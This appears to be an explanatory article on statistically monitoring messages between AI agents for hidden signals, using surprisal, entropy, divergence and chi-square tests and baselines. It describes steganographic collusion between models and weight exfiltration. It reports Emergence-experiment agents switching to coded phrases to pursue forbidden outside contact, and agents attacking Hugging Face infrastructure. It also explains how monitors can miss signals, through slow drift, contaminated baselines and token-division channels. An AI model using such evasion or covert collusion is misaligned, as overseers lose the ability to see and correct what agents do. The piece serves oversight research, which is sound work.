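# Statistical monitoring of messages between AI models for anomalies and hidden signals

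## What does a monitor see when AI models send each other text?

Statistical monitoring of messages between AI models means logging what the models write to one another, comparing it with ordinary traffic, and investigating whatever differs. The models are large language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece using patterns from their training data. Developers often combine several of them in one system where, for example, a planner proposes a strategy, a critic replies, and a coder edits the plan. The models usually exchange ordinary text, which leaves a readable record. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) notes that this record also serves as an audit log.

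The *sender* is the model that writes a message, the *receiver* is the model that reads it, and the *monitor* is the person or program that inspects the messages between them. A monitor that reads the log will catch a plainly worded problem. Statistics are used to find what a reader would miss, such as a slow change in how the models write or a *hidden signal*, which is information that a message carries to the receiver through an arrangement the monitor doesn't know about.

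### Tokens, probabilities and seeds

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, items from a fixed vocabulary that often has around 100,000 entries. A token is usually a word or part of a word. English tokens average about four characters, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives averages from 3.6 for some poetry to 4.8 for web pages.

To write the next token, the model first computes a score $z_i$ for every item $i$ in the vocabulary, given everything in its input so far. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

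$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

This is the *next-token distribution*. The *temperature* $T$ controls how concentrated it is. When $T$ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and raising $T$ spreads the probability over more tokens.

The software then draws one token from the distribution, which is called *sampling*. Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.5, "contains" 0.3, and all other tokens together 0.2. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, which lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number, and writes the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.62 gives "contains". A generator computes this random-looking number from a starting value, the *seed*, and the token's position in the reply, so the same seed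 and probabilities always give the same token at a given position.

Suppose a planning agent asks a data agent how many rows a file has, and the data agent runs a count and answers, "The file has 212 rows." A full log would hold the request, the reply, the model's name, the temperature, the seed, and the reply's tokens with their IDs, which are their numbers in the vocabulary. A monitor with a copy of the model can add each token's probability to the log. The numbers below are illustrative.

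| Position | Token | Identity | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 791 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | file | 1052 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | has | 706 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 212 | 11003 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | rows | 7123 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 6 | . | 13 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The number 212 is nearly certain here because the sender's input already contained the result of the count. A monitor who scored the same reply without that input would give 212 a very low probability. Every statistic in this field similarly depends on the *baseline*, the probability distribution that the monitor treats as normal traffic. Building a good baseline is a separate problem.

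Real logs often contain less than this example. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording calls to AI models, cover the model's name, the temperature, the token counts, and the seed if the request included one. Recording the text of the messages is opt-in, with a warning that the text probably contains sensitive information. If the operator doesn't opt in, there is no message text to test.

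### The basic measures

*Surprisal* is how unexpected one token was. For a token $x_t$ that had probability $p(x_t)$ given everything before it, the surprisal in bits is

$$s(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t)$$

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisals of the six tokens in the table add up to about 3 bits.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal to expect before the draw, over all the tokens the model might write:

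$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a 90% chance, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits because the outcome is easier to predict. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures its uncertainty before it writes, from the entropy of the tokens it wrote, which measures how varied the output was. A monitor can compute the entropy of the written tokens from the log alone, but computing the entropy of the next-token distribution requires the model's probabilities, and a commercial provider may share only some of them. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so entropy computed from their figures was slightly too low.

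*Perplexity* describes a whole text of $n$ tokens as scored by some reference model. It takes the average surprisal and undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} s(x_t)}$$

The reply about the file averages half a bit per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.4. This means the model's average uncertainty at each step was about the same as for a choice among 1.4 equally likely tokens.

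*Relative entropy*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the data agent normally writes "has" nine times in ten and "contains" the tenth time, then one week starts using them equally often. The relative entropy of the new habit from the old one is 0.74 bits per choice. This is the average evidence each choice gives a monitor deciding between the two habits. Ten choices give about 7.4 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly 165 to 1 in favour of the change. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them here gives 0.53 bits.

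All of these produce a score, and the monitor flags traffic that scores above a chosen threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent traffic that it flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of traffic with hidden signals that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. When signals are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged messages are innocent. If 10 messages in 10,000 carry a signal, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will flag nine of them along with about a hundred innocent ones.

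### The prisoners' problem

The standard story in research on hidden messages is the *prisoners' problem*, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984. In the version in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. The warden, Eve, reads every letter they send each other. If anything looks suspicious, she stops the correspondence and punishes them. Encrypting the letters wouldn't help, because a page of cipher is itself suspicious, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

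Hiding the existence of a message in this way is called *steganography*. *Steganalysis* is Eve's task of detecting that a letter carries a hidden message, without necessarily decoding it. The plan is the *payload*, and the *covert rate* is how much of it gets through per letter, or per token.

For AI models, Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver, and Eve is the monitor. The baseline is what Eve expects a normal message to look like. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of monitor. The weakest sees only the channels, while a stronger one can also see each agent's internal state and simulate what the agent would do. Either can be passive or active. An active monitor may also inject its own messages, and if it is the stronger kind, it may alter the agents' states.

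A monitor of AI models can be in a stronger position than Eve is in the prison story. Eve cannot rerun Alice's mind to see whether an innocent Alice would have written the same letter, but a company that operates the sending model can come close to doing that.

### Counts, replay and a ceiling

Messages consist of tokens, which a monitor can count exactly. It can always tell whether two tokens are the same, so a frequency table has no measurement error. Any remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of messages and the choice of baseline.

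Tokens also let a monitor check a message by replaying it. With the sender's model, input and seed, the monitor can generate the reply again and compare the two position by position. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly in such a comparison. The remaining mismatches can occur without tampering. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a sum slightly, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured innocent mismatches in four models at between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of whole replies contained at least one, so a single mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering.

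Then there is the ceiling on what a message can carry. Each token is one choice from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, so, as *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) sets out, $n$ tokens can carry at most

$$C = n \log_2 |V|$$

bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 16.6 bits per token. A message of 500 tokens could hold at most 8,300 bits, or one kilobyte.

No sender gets near this figure while writing readable text. It would have to use every item in the vocabulary equally often, whatever came before, and any monitor would notice the resulting gibberish. Rinberg and colleagues build on the basic result that a steganographic scheme can transmit only as much information as there is entropy in its output distribution. A sender that wants its messages to keep the distribution of normal ones is therefore limited in practice to the entropy of the model's own writing, which is much lower than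 this figure.

That entropy is small. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of choices per token, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. On science and mathematics exam questions, six models had between 1.23 and 1.35 effective choices, or 0.30 to 0.43 bits per token. The number was higher for story writing, where one model had 4.05 effective choices before its first round of training as an assistant, 2.35 afterward, and 2.17 (about 1.1 bits) after further training on people's preferences. At these rates, a 500-token message can carry about 150 to 560 bits, compared with the 8,300 that the vocabulary alone would allow.

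These figures come from particular models and settings, and the exam figures were measured at a low temperature, which narrows the model's choices. Traffic between agents may also vary more within a single task. In a small agent experiment, Yang and colleagues found that unexpected feedback from the environment raised the number of effective choices at the next step.

The room is also spread very unevenly. In step-by-step reasoning text, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that about half of all tokens had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth had more than 0.672, which is under one bit whether the figure is in bits or nats. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern over 45.9 million tokens, where the 60% with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy. At most positions the model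 effectively has one option, so a different token there would stand out at once.

Models that exchange continuous internal states instead of tokens have a much higher limit on how much information they can send at once. Liu puts the raw capacity of a single state at more than 40,000 bits, compared with 15 to 17 for a token. The monitor also sees less. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone auditing the transcript sees the receiver's eventual action but not the private state that shaped it.

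### The same text in different tokens

A monitor that logs only the text of each message can't reliably recover the tokens later, because different token sequences can produce the same text. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a note from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives the example of the word "HAVING". A model may write it as H + AVING, while software that splits the finished text into tokens again produces HAV + ING. The word looks the same to a reader, but the two sequences contain different tokens and have different probabilities.

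A model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) always divides a given text the same way, called the *canonical* division. Models learn from text divided this way but don't always follow it in their own output. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, asked models to translate, correct or rephrase short texts, 100 times each with different seeds. The outputs included the same German sentence, letter for letter, in both 26 and 28 tokens. In Turkish and Swahili, a GPT model produced identical texts with different token counts for at least 7% of the prompts.

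A monitor that assumes the wrong division of the text into tokens will compute the wrong surprisal, and its replay check will report mismatches that never happened. The division can also carry a message that someone reading only the text would not see, a danger raised in *The Challenge of Monitoring Covert Interactions and Behavioral Shifts in LLM Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. If the system passes messages along as plain text, the receiver's tokenizer divides them afresh and the signal is lost, so it survives only where the receiver, or an accomplice, gets the original tokens. An unusual division is not evidence of anything by itself, because Chatzi and colleagues often saw unusual divisions in ordinary output.

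So the log should keep the text for human readers and the token identities for the statistics. The OpenTelemetry conventions list token counts but no field for identities, and several of the commercial services that Chatzi and colleagues tested returned only text and a count. The count is still of some use, because a monitor with the right tokenizer can compare it with the canonical length. Operators who run their own models can use vLLM, which since version 0.10.2 can return the exact token identities of both the prompt and the reply on request. This feature was added to make training more stable, and LMSYS (2026), which develops similar software, recommends keeping exact token sequences through long agent runs for the same reason.

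### Three explanations for odd traffic

When a statistic does stand out, there are three quite different things that could be behind it.

The first is an arrangement between two models, which Motwani and colleagues call *secret collusion*. The sender chooses the tokens that carry the signal, and the receiver must know how to read them, either because they already share a convention or because each can work out the same one independently. Secret collusion doesn't require an intent to deceive. If colluding helps the models achieve their main objective and only detected collusion is penalised, training towards that objective favours hidden collusion over both honest work and open collusion.

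An attacker who controls the server running a model can change the model's output before it is sent, without the model's involvement. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who does this to smuggle out the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. An outside accomplice, who need not be an AI model, decodes the signal. A clean copy of the model is a strong reference here because it shows what the server should have sent. It helps much less against collusion, since faithfully re-running a colluding sender may produce the same colluding message. Rinberg and colleagues therefore exclude from their defence the case of a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

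Finally, odd language may have no hidden purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Its effects included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. A monitor that measures only surprisal can't easily distinguish a stray Thai word in an English exchange from a clumsy hidden signal. Rinberg and colleagues count it as a benefit that their checks catch such faults as well as attacks, but an operator can't tell from an alarm alone which of the two caused it.

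## What counts as normal traffic, and how is the baseline built?

A monitor can identify an unusual message only by comparing it with a baseline of normal traffic. Suppose an engineer tells the data agent in the earlier example to answer in a machine-readable format, so it sends `{"rows": 212}` instead of "The file has 212 rows." Almost every token in the new reply is surprising compared with English prose, but none is surprising compared with other replies in the same format. If the monitor's baseline doesn't account for the new instruction, every reply will raise a false alarm.

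The four main candidates for a baseline are human writing, the sender model's own next-token distribution, earlier messages from the same agents, and messages from similar agents on the same task.

### Human writing

Human writing is the easiest baseline to use because the monitor needs only the text of the messages and a public language model to score them, not access to the sender.

Models often have harmless reasons to write unlike people. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for correct answers per token written. This training removes prose that carries little information and leaves variable assignments, markers for subgoals, verification tags and short operators. Symbols remain if they help the models reach the right answer, whether or not they mean anything to a human reader. The models start from notation and abbreviations they learned from people,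 but a monitor with a baseline of English prose would still score the result as highly unusual.

The same monitor would miss a signal hidden in fluent English. If the data agent began choosing between "has" and "contains" by a secret rule, using each half the time instead of its usual nine to one, every sentence would still be good English. The monitor wouldn't detect the change because a baseline of human writing doesn't include this agent's habits.

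### The sender's own probabilities

A monitor with access to the sender's model can compute how likely that model was to write each token. This requires the model's weights or its full probabilities, the sampling settings, and everything in the sender's input. The resulting baseline is specific to each message and accounts for what the sender had just read, such as the number 212.

False alarms here come mainly from inaccurate records. For example, a sender running at a temperature of 1 might give "has" a probability of 0.5 and "contains" 0.3. When it writes one of the two, it will use "contains" 37.5% of the time. If the log wrongly gives the temperature as 0.5, the monitor's baseline will be 26.5%, and an ordinary sender will appear to overuse the word.

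The more serious weakness, which replaying a colluding sender shares, is that the model's own distribution can include the signal if training has made signalling a habit. The arrangement to signal can also be in the input. Suppose an earlier message from an accomplice leads the sender to write "contains" as a sign. With that message in the input, the model might give the word a probability of 0.95, for a surprisal of 0.07 bits, so the coded word can look innocent. Without it, the probability is 0.3 and the surprisal is 1.74 bits, but leaving out context also makes an innocent 212 look suspicious.

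### Earlier messages from the same agents

A monitor that has only a log can compare this week's messages with last month's. The comparison catches the change from "has" to "contains", because the old messages show which word the agent usually used. It also raises an alarm whenever the agents get a new task, the operator updates the model, or the agents adopt a useful new abbreviation.

A signal that was present before logging began won't stand out at all. A slow change can also go undetected if the monitor keeps replacing its baseline with recent traffic. If the share of "contains" starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a week, the relative entropy between one week and the next is always below 0.001 bits per choice. After 40 weeks the share is 50%, and the relative entropy compared with the original traffic is 0.74 bits per choice. Keeping a fixed sample of old traffic alongside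 the recent one avoids this problem but causes more alarms about known changes.

### Similar agents on the same task

The remaining option is to compare one group of agents with others doing the same work. The operator needs logs from several deployments, or the money to run extra copies. If a new kind of task changes every group's writing at once, the groups still resemble each other and the monitor raises no alarm.

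Groups with the same task can develop different habits without hiding anything. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from the university City St George's, describes groups of 24 to 200 agents that settled on shared names with no central coordination. A monitor that compared two such groups could easily mistake a local convention for a secret code.

This comparison misses anything that all the groups do. Copies of one model may each work out the same hidden convention independently, so it appears on both sides and cancels out. Adding a different model would prevent this, but different models also write differently for ordinary reasons.

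### Task, role and format

Whichever source the monitor uses, one baseline for all traffic won't work well. Let $c$ stand for a context, meaning a particular combination of task, role and message format. If $w_c$ is that context's share of the traffic, the pooled distribution is

$$\bar{Q}(x) = \sum_c w_c \, Q(x \mid c)$$

The pooled frequency of a token can shift more when only the shares $w_c$ change than when one kind of agent starts behaving unusually. Suppose opening braces make up 10% of the tokens that coding agents write and 0.1% of the tokens that planning agents write, and each kind of agent produces half the traffic. The pooled figure is then 5.05%. If coding agents write 80% of the tokens on a busy day, it rises to 8.02%, although neither kind of agent uses braces more often than before. If the shares stay equal but the planning agents' use of braces rises tenfold, to 1%, the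 pooled figure rises only to 5.5%.

Small features of a task can greatly affect what normal traffic looks like. *GlossoGen* (2026) studied agents in a simulated emergency-response task where each agent had different information and a limited message budget. With that limit and a postmortem stage, the more capable agents developed non-English languages with their own productive grammatical rules. New agents could learn these languages, and so could some models that were too weak to invent one. An operator who tightens a message budget to save money could therefore make the existing baseline useless.

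Separate baselines for each context solve the pooling problem but leave less data for each one. Five tasks, four roles and three formats make 60 contexts, so a log of 60,000 messages provides an average of 1,000 per context. If a harmless phrase appears on average once in 1,000 messages, a baseline of that size has a 37% chance of missing it, and the phrase will then look new when it next appears. The sender's own distribution helps here because the input normally states the task, role and format, so the model takes them into account without the monitor having to sort messages.

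### The Emergence experiment

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence reported an experiment that gives an idea of how quickly agents can depart from a baseline. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the platform used in the experiment, with an earlier 15-day study of five simulated worlds. Agents on the platform share a virtual space with live news and weather, and each has more than 120 tools.

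*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes a new experiment in which Emergence set up eight worlds with the same rules and ten agents in each. Seven worlds each ran on a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth used a mixture of models. The researchers watched for 16 days, except in the Grok world, which collapsed on the fourth day.

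Some agents coined phrases that others picked up. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said, "These agents were not instructed to invent a language," according to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account. The counts below come from Fernández de Lis.

| World | Phrase | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | ledger remembers who | Past actions stay on record and affect an agent's standing | Nearly 5,000 |
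| Mixed | cold read | Independent verification, used to settle disputes | 1,472 |
| Claude | name-first | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| GPT | clean null | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |

Many messages also became hard to follow. Fernández de Lis reports that the researchers couldn't understand close to 55% of messages in the Gemini world within the first days, 50% for GPT and over 40% for Claude. The share reached 20% for DeepSeek and stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral for almost the whole experiment.

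In The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, reporters who had read Emergence's full report gave lower percentages than these: 40% for Gemini, 35% for GPT and 30% for Claude. The higher numbers may be early peaks and the lower ones averages for the run. The Insider also explains that the raters were language models, which were told to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning of a message. So the figures don't measure how many messages human readers failed to understand, although much of the press coverage implied that they did.

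At least some of the strange messages make sense once the reader knows the vocabulary. One Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, so the agent was apparently saying that the paper had become more accurate with each of three reviews.

A monitor that counts phrases would flag this traffic almost regardless of what the phrases meant. "Ledger remembers who" appeared about 300 times a day among ten agents, and the phrase hardly exists in human writing. Comparing the worlds would also raise alarms, because each had its own expressions despite the shared rules. If the baseline were recent traffic, the alarms would probably come in the early days and stop as the phrases became part of it. A monitor that used the sender's own probabilities might not flag an established phrase, since a model tends to assign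 a high probability to a phrase it has just read many times.

The phrase counts also don't match the legibility ratings. Mistral's agents produced the most repeated phrase in the table, yet their messages were among the easiest to understand. A phrase counter could easily have raised its strongest alarm in one of the most readable worlds.

According to The Insider, Emergence's researchers say that shared jargon alone is not a sign of deliberate concealment. In *Gli agenti IA si inventano un linguaggio e un gergo tutto loro* (2026), the Italian news agency AGI's summary of the coverage, the linguist Niall Curry suggests that shared abbreviations could reduce the amount of text agents need and so lower computing costs. Efficiency would explain "clean null" better than it would explain a slogan that agents repeated thousands of times.

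One reported episode does look like concealment. Some Claude agents were trying to develop their virtual economy through contact with people outside the simulation, which the researchers had forbidden. AGI, citing El País, reports that once the system enforced the ban, the agents stopped openly using the word "contact" and pursued the same aim in coded phrases. A frequency count would have shown "contact" disappearing, but the word would also have disappeared if the agents had obeyed. A monitor would have to look at what the agents did next to tell the two cases apart.

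According to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026), however, Nitta told the magazine *Science* that the company doesn't know why the agents write this way but sees clear evidence of attempts to be less transparent than it expected. The "contact" episode supports that view for one group of agents, but it doesn't show that "cold read" or "name-first" had a hidden purpose.

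Agents have also used similar language while causing real harm. Exame describes an investigation by METR, an independent AI safety evaluator, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents' messages had become so compressed that METR's researchers struggled to interpret them. A monitor that dismissed all odd shorthand as harmless slang would have been wrong in this case.

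### The odd vocabulary of o3

In another unexplained case, Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 used non-standard language in its reasoning traces, the working text that a model writes before it answers. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues reproduce one passage in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) and conclude that its unusual wording could be benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Measuring its perplexity would confirm that the passage is unusual, which is already clear from reading it, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

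Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used invented jargon during long training runs but normal language with people. A baseline built from their conversations with people would therefore be a poor guide to how the same models write in training.

### Signals already in the baseline

So far the baseline itself has been free of hidden signals. If a monitor builds it from past traffic, that may not be true.

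Return to the data agent, which chooses "has" 90% of the time when it is innocent and 50% of the time when it is signalling. Suppose that, unknown to the monitor, a fifth of the choices in the old log came from signalling. The baseline then puts "has" at 82%:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

Against this baseline, a message stream made up entirely of signalling gives 0.38 bits of evidence per choice instead of 0.74, so the monitor needs almost twice as many choices to reach the same confidence. If the agent keeps using a fifth of its choices to signal, as before, the new traffic matches the old exactly, and the relative entropy is zero however long the monitor watches.

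If the log already contains hidden signals, collecting more of the same traffic only measures the contaminated mixture more precisely. Removing the strangest messages works only if hidden signals look strange, and it also discards harmless jargon that the baseline should include. Cleaning the log properly requires knowing which messages carried a signal, which is what the baseline was meant to help detect.

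### Is a benign reference circular?

Anwar and colleagues base an argument about reasoning traces on this difficulty. Traditional steganalysis compares suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent text. Building that distribution for a model's reasoning requires traces that contain no hidden content, but checking that a trace contains none requires a working detector, which in turn depends on the distribution.

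Anwar and colleagues point out that normal reasoning varies a good deal between models and training methods, so a reference distribution borrowed from one model may not suit another. Researchers have instead asked a second model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible, much as Emergence did with its agents' messages. This method can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal and flag harmless side effects of training that look bizarre.

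The argument is strong if inspecting a text is the only way to tell whether it is benign. But an operator can sometimes use the source of messages between agents to tell whether they are benign.

A baseline is easiest to build when the threat is an attacker who has tampered with a server. A clean copy of the model can then supply the baseline, so nobody has to work out which old messages were normal.

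When the model itself is the suspect, the operator could run a trusted model on the same tasks and use its messages as the baseline. The operator needs a reason to trust that model other than how its messages look, for example that it is too weak to devise or follow a hidden code. This avoids using the suspect model's own messages to define what is normal. But a weaker model will write differently even when both are honest, so the baseline is more useful for spotting large departures than small ones.

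In a controlled run, the operator keeps the suspect model but changes its circumstances. The operator might give it the same task without a secret worth passing on, or replace the receiver with a fresh model that shares no history with it. If the sender's word choice shifts when its usual partner returns, the partner's presence has made a difference that the monitor can investigate. The control run doesn't have to be completely free of hidden signals, as long as it lacks the factor being tested. This experiment is harder to do with reasoning traces, because the same model writes and uses the trace.

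Controlled runs will miss a sender that signals out of habit, because it will signal in both conditions. They can also show a difference when there is no hidden signal, because an honest sender may explain itself more fully to a stranger. The replacement must remain unfamiliar with the sender's messages, since newcomers in *GlossoGen* were able to learn the languages that earlier agents had invented.

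The circularity argument therefore applies only partly to messages. Anwar and colleagues make a milder claim when they include communication between models, saying that benign samples are difficult to obtain and certify. For an operator who has clean copies, trusted models and the means to run experiments, the problems are mostly expense and a baseline that fits imperfectly. For an outsider who has only a log of unknown history, the circularity argument applies almost in full.

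They propose dropping the reference distribution and instead comparing how much a message helps the receiver with how much it helps a trusted agent of similar ability, which they call the Sentinel. The comparison still requires something known to be clean, because the Sentinel must not know the code.

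## What do frequency counts, entropy and perplexity reveal about a message?

Once a monitor has a baseline, it must turn each message into a score. The usual scores are based on counts of single tokens, counts of token sequences, two measures of distance between distributions, the entropy of the message, and its perplexity under a reference model. Each score discards some of the information in the message, so one score can detect a signal that another misses.

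The differences are easy to see with a sender that has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and draws each one independently of the tokens before it. Their baseline probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits per token and a perplexity of 3.36. The table shows how six 200-token messages score against this baseline. Two of the scores, chi-square and Jensen-Shannon divergence, are new here and measure how far the token counts lie from the baseline.

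| Message | Shares of A, B, C, D (%) | Chi-square | Relative entropy (bits) | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50, 25, 12.5, 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| Even | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 4.76 |
| Swapped | 25, 50, 12.5, 12.5 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| Only A | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 2.00 |
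| A and C | 62.5, 0, 37.5, 0 | 181 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 3.36 |
| Reordered | 50, 25, 12.5, 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.36 |

The ordinary message is idealised, because the counts in a real message would differ slightly from the baseline by chance. The reordered message repeats the pattern ABACABAD 25 times.

### Counting single tokens

The chi-square test compares the number of times each token appeared, $X_j$, with the number expected in $n$ tokens if its baseline probability is $q_j$:

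$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{(X_j - nq_j)^2}{nq_j}$$

Here $K$ is the number of token types. The baseline implies 100 As, 50 Bs, 25 Cs and 25 Ds in 200 tokens. The even message has 50 of each, so A, C and D each add 25 to the statistic and B adds nothing, for a total of 75. For ordinary messages from this sender, the statistic would average about 3 and exceed 11.3 only once in a hundred messages.

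The monitor needs the token identities and a table of baseline frequencies, but no access to any model. The test does not measure token order, so the reordered message, which has exactly the expected counts, scores zero. Its 200 tokens can be arranged in about $2^{339}$ ways, so their order alone can encode about 339 bits, compared with 350 bits of entropy in 200 tokens drawn freely from the baseline.

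The threshold of 11.3 relies on an approximation that is unreliable when expected counts are small. Penn State's statistics lesson *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests* gives the rule of thumb that each expected count should be at least 5, and a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, mentions a similar rule of five data points per group. Messages from the four-token sender satisfy the rule once they reach 40 tokens. A normal message from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary falls far short, because 500 tokens spread over that vocabulary average 0.005 per token type.

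At such low counts, a single harmless word can dominate the test result. If a token with a probability of one in ten million appears once in 500 tokens, it adds about 20,000 to chi-square. The monitor could pool rare tokens into larger groups, but it would then miss any swap between tokens in the same group. *Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions* (2017) adds that comparing two samples is a different problem from comparing one sample with known probabilities. A monitor that uses a log of old messages as its baseline is comparing two samples.

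Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, describe a modified statistic that copes better with a large vocabulary:

$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{(X_j - nq_j)^2 - X_j}{\max(q_j,\, 1/K)}$$

Subtracting $X_j$ almost cancels the contribution of a rare token that appears once, while a rare token that appears repeatedly still raises the score. The floor of $1/K$ in the denominator stops extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the score. The monitor can find the threshold by simulation, since no standard table lists it for this statistic. It generates many messages of the same length from the baseline, scores them, and chooses the value that only 1% exceed.

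The smallest departure from the baseline that a test can reliably detect scales as $K^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ for the hardest baselines, according to Balakrishnan and Wasserman. A test can therefore detect large departures once $n$ is comparable to $\sqrt{K}$, even though most of the vocabulary hasn't appeared by then. For a vocabulary of 100,000, $\sqrt{K}$ is about 316, though constant factors change the exact number needed. Detection is easier when the baseline concentrates on a few tokens, as language models' baselines do.

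### Counting sequences

Engineers who test random number generators also have to look for patterns that simple counts miss. NIST's *Guide to the Statistical Tests* describes fifteen tests. The first checks only whether ones and zeros are about equally common, so the sequence 01010101 would pass. Another counts how often each overlapping pattern of $m$ bits occurs, and with $m = 2$ it would show that 00 and 11 never appear.

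A monitor can count pairs or triples of tokens in the same way. If the four-token sender draws its tokens independently, the expected number of times that token $i$ is followed by token $j$ is

$$E_{ij} = (n-1)\,q_i q_j$$

For 200 tokens, this gives about 50 occurrences of AA and 25 of AB. The reordered message contains no AA and 50 ABs, so pair counts reveal the reordering. In real messages, tokens depend on the ones before them, so a monitor would replace $q_i q_j$ with pair frequencies from earlier traffic.

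Sequence counts need the complete token order and far more data. Even the toy sender has 16 possible pairs, and the four rarest have an expected count of only about 3 in 200 tokens, below the rule of five's minimum. A vocabulary of 100,000 has ten billion pairs. Overlapping pairs also share tokens, so they aren't independent and the usual chi-square threshold doesn't apply. Simulation can provide a valid threshold, but it doesn't fix the shortage of data.

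Counting pairs also misses some rearrangements, because a message can have the expected number of every pair but unexpected numbers of some triples. Counting triples can likewise miss anomalies in longer sequences. Counting longer patterns therefore covers more kinds of signal, but it provides less evidence about each pattern.

### Distance from the baseline

Relative entropy can also compare a message's observed token frequencies, $\hat P$, with the baseline, $Q$. The even and swapped messages each score 0.25 bits per token, or 50 bits in total. Relative entropy requires the same access as chi-square and usually gives a similar result. Multiplying it by $2n \ln 2$ gives the likelihood-ratio statistic, which Balakrishnan and Wasserman present as the main classical alternative to chi-square. That statistic is 69.3 for either message, compared with a chi-square of 75. The advantage of relative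 entropy is that it has an interpretable unit, bits of evidence per token.

Like chi-square, it ignores the order of tokens. It also gives an infinite score to any message containing a token that never appeared in the log used to build the baseline, because the formula divides by that token's baseline probability, which is zero. Monitors avoid this by assigning a small probability to unseen tokens, but the size of that probability then affects the score of every message containing one.

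Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, define it as

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

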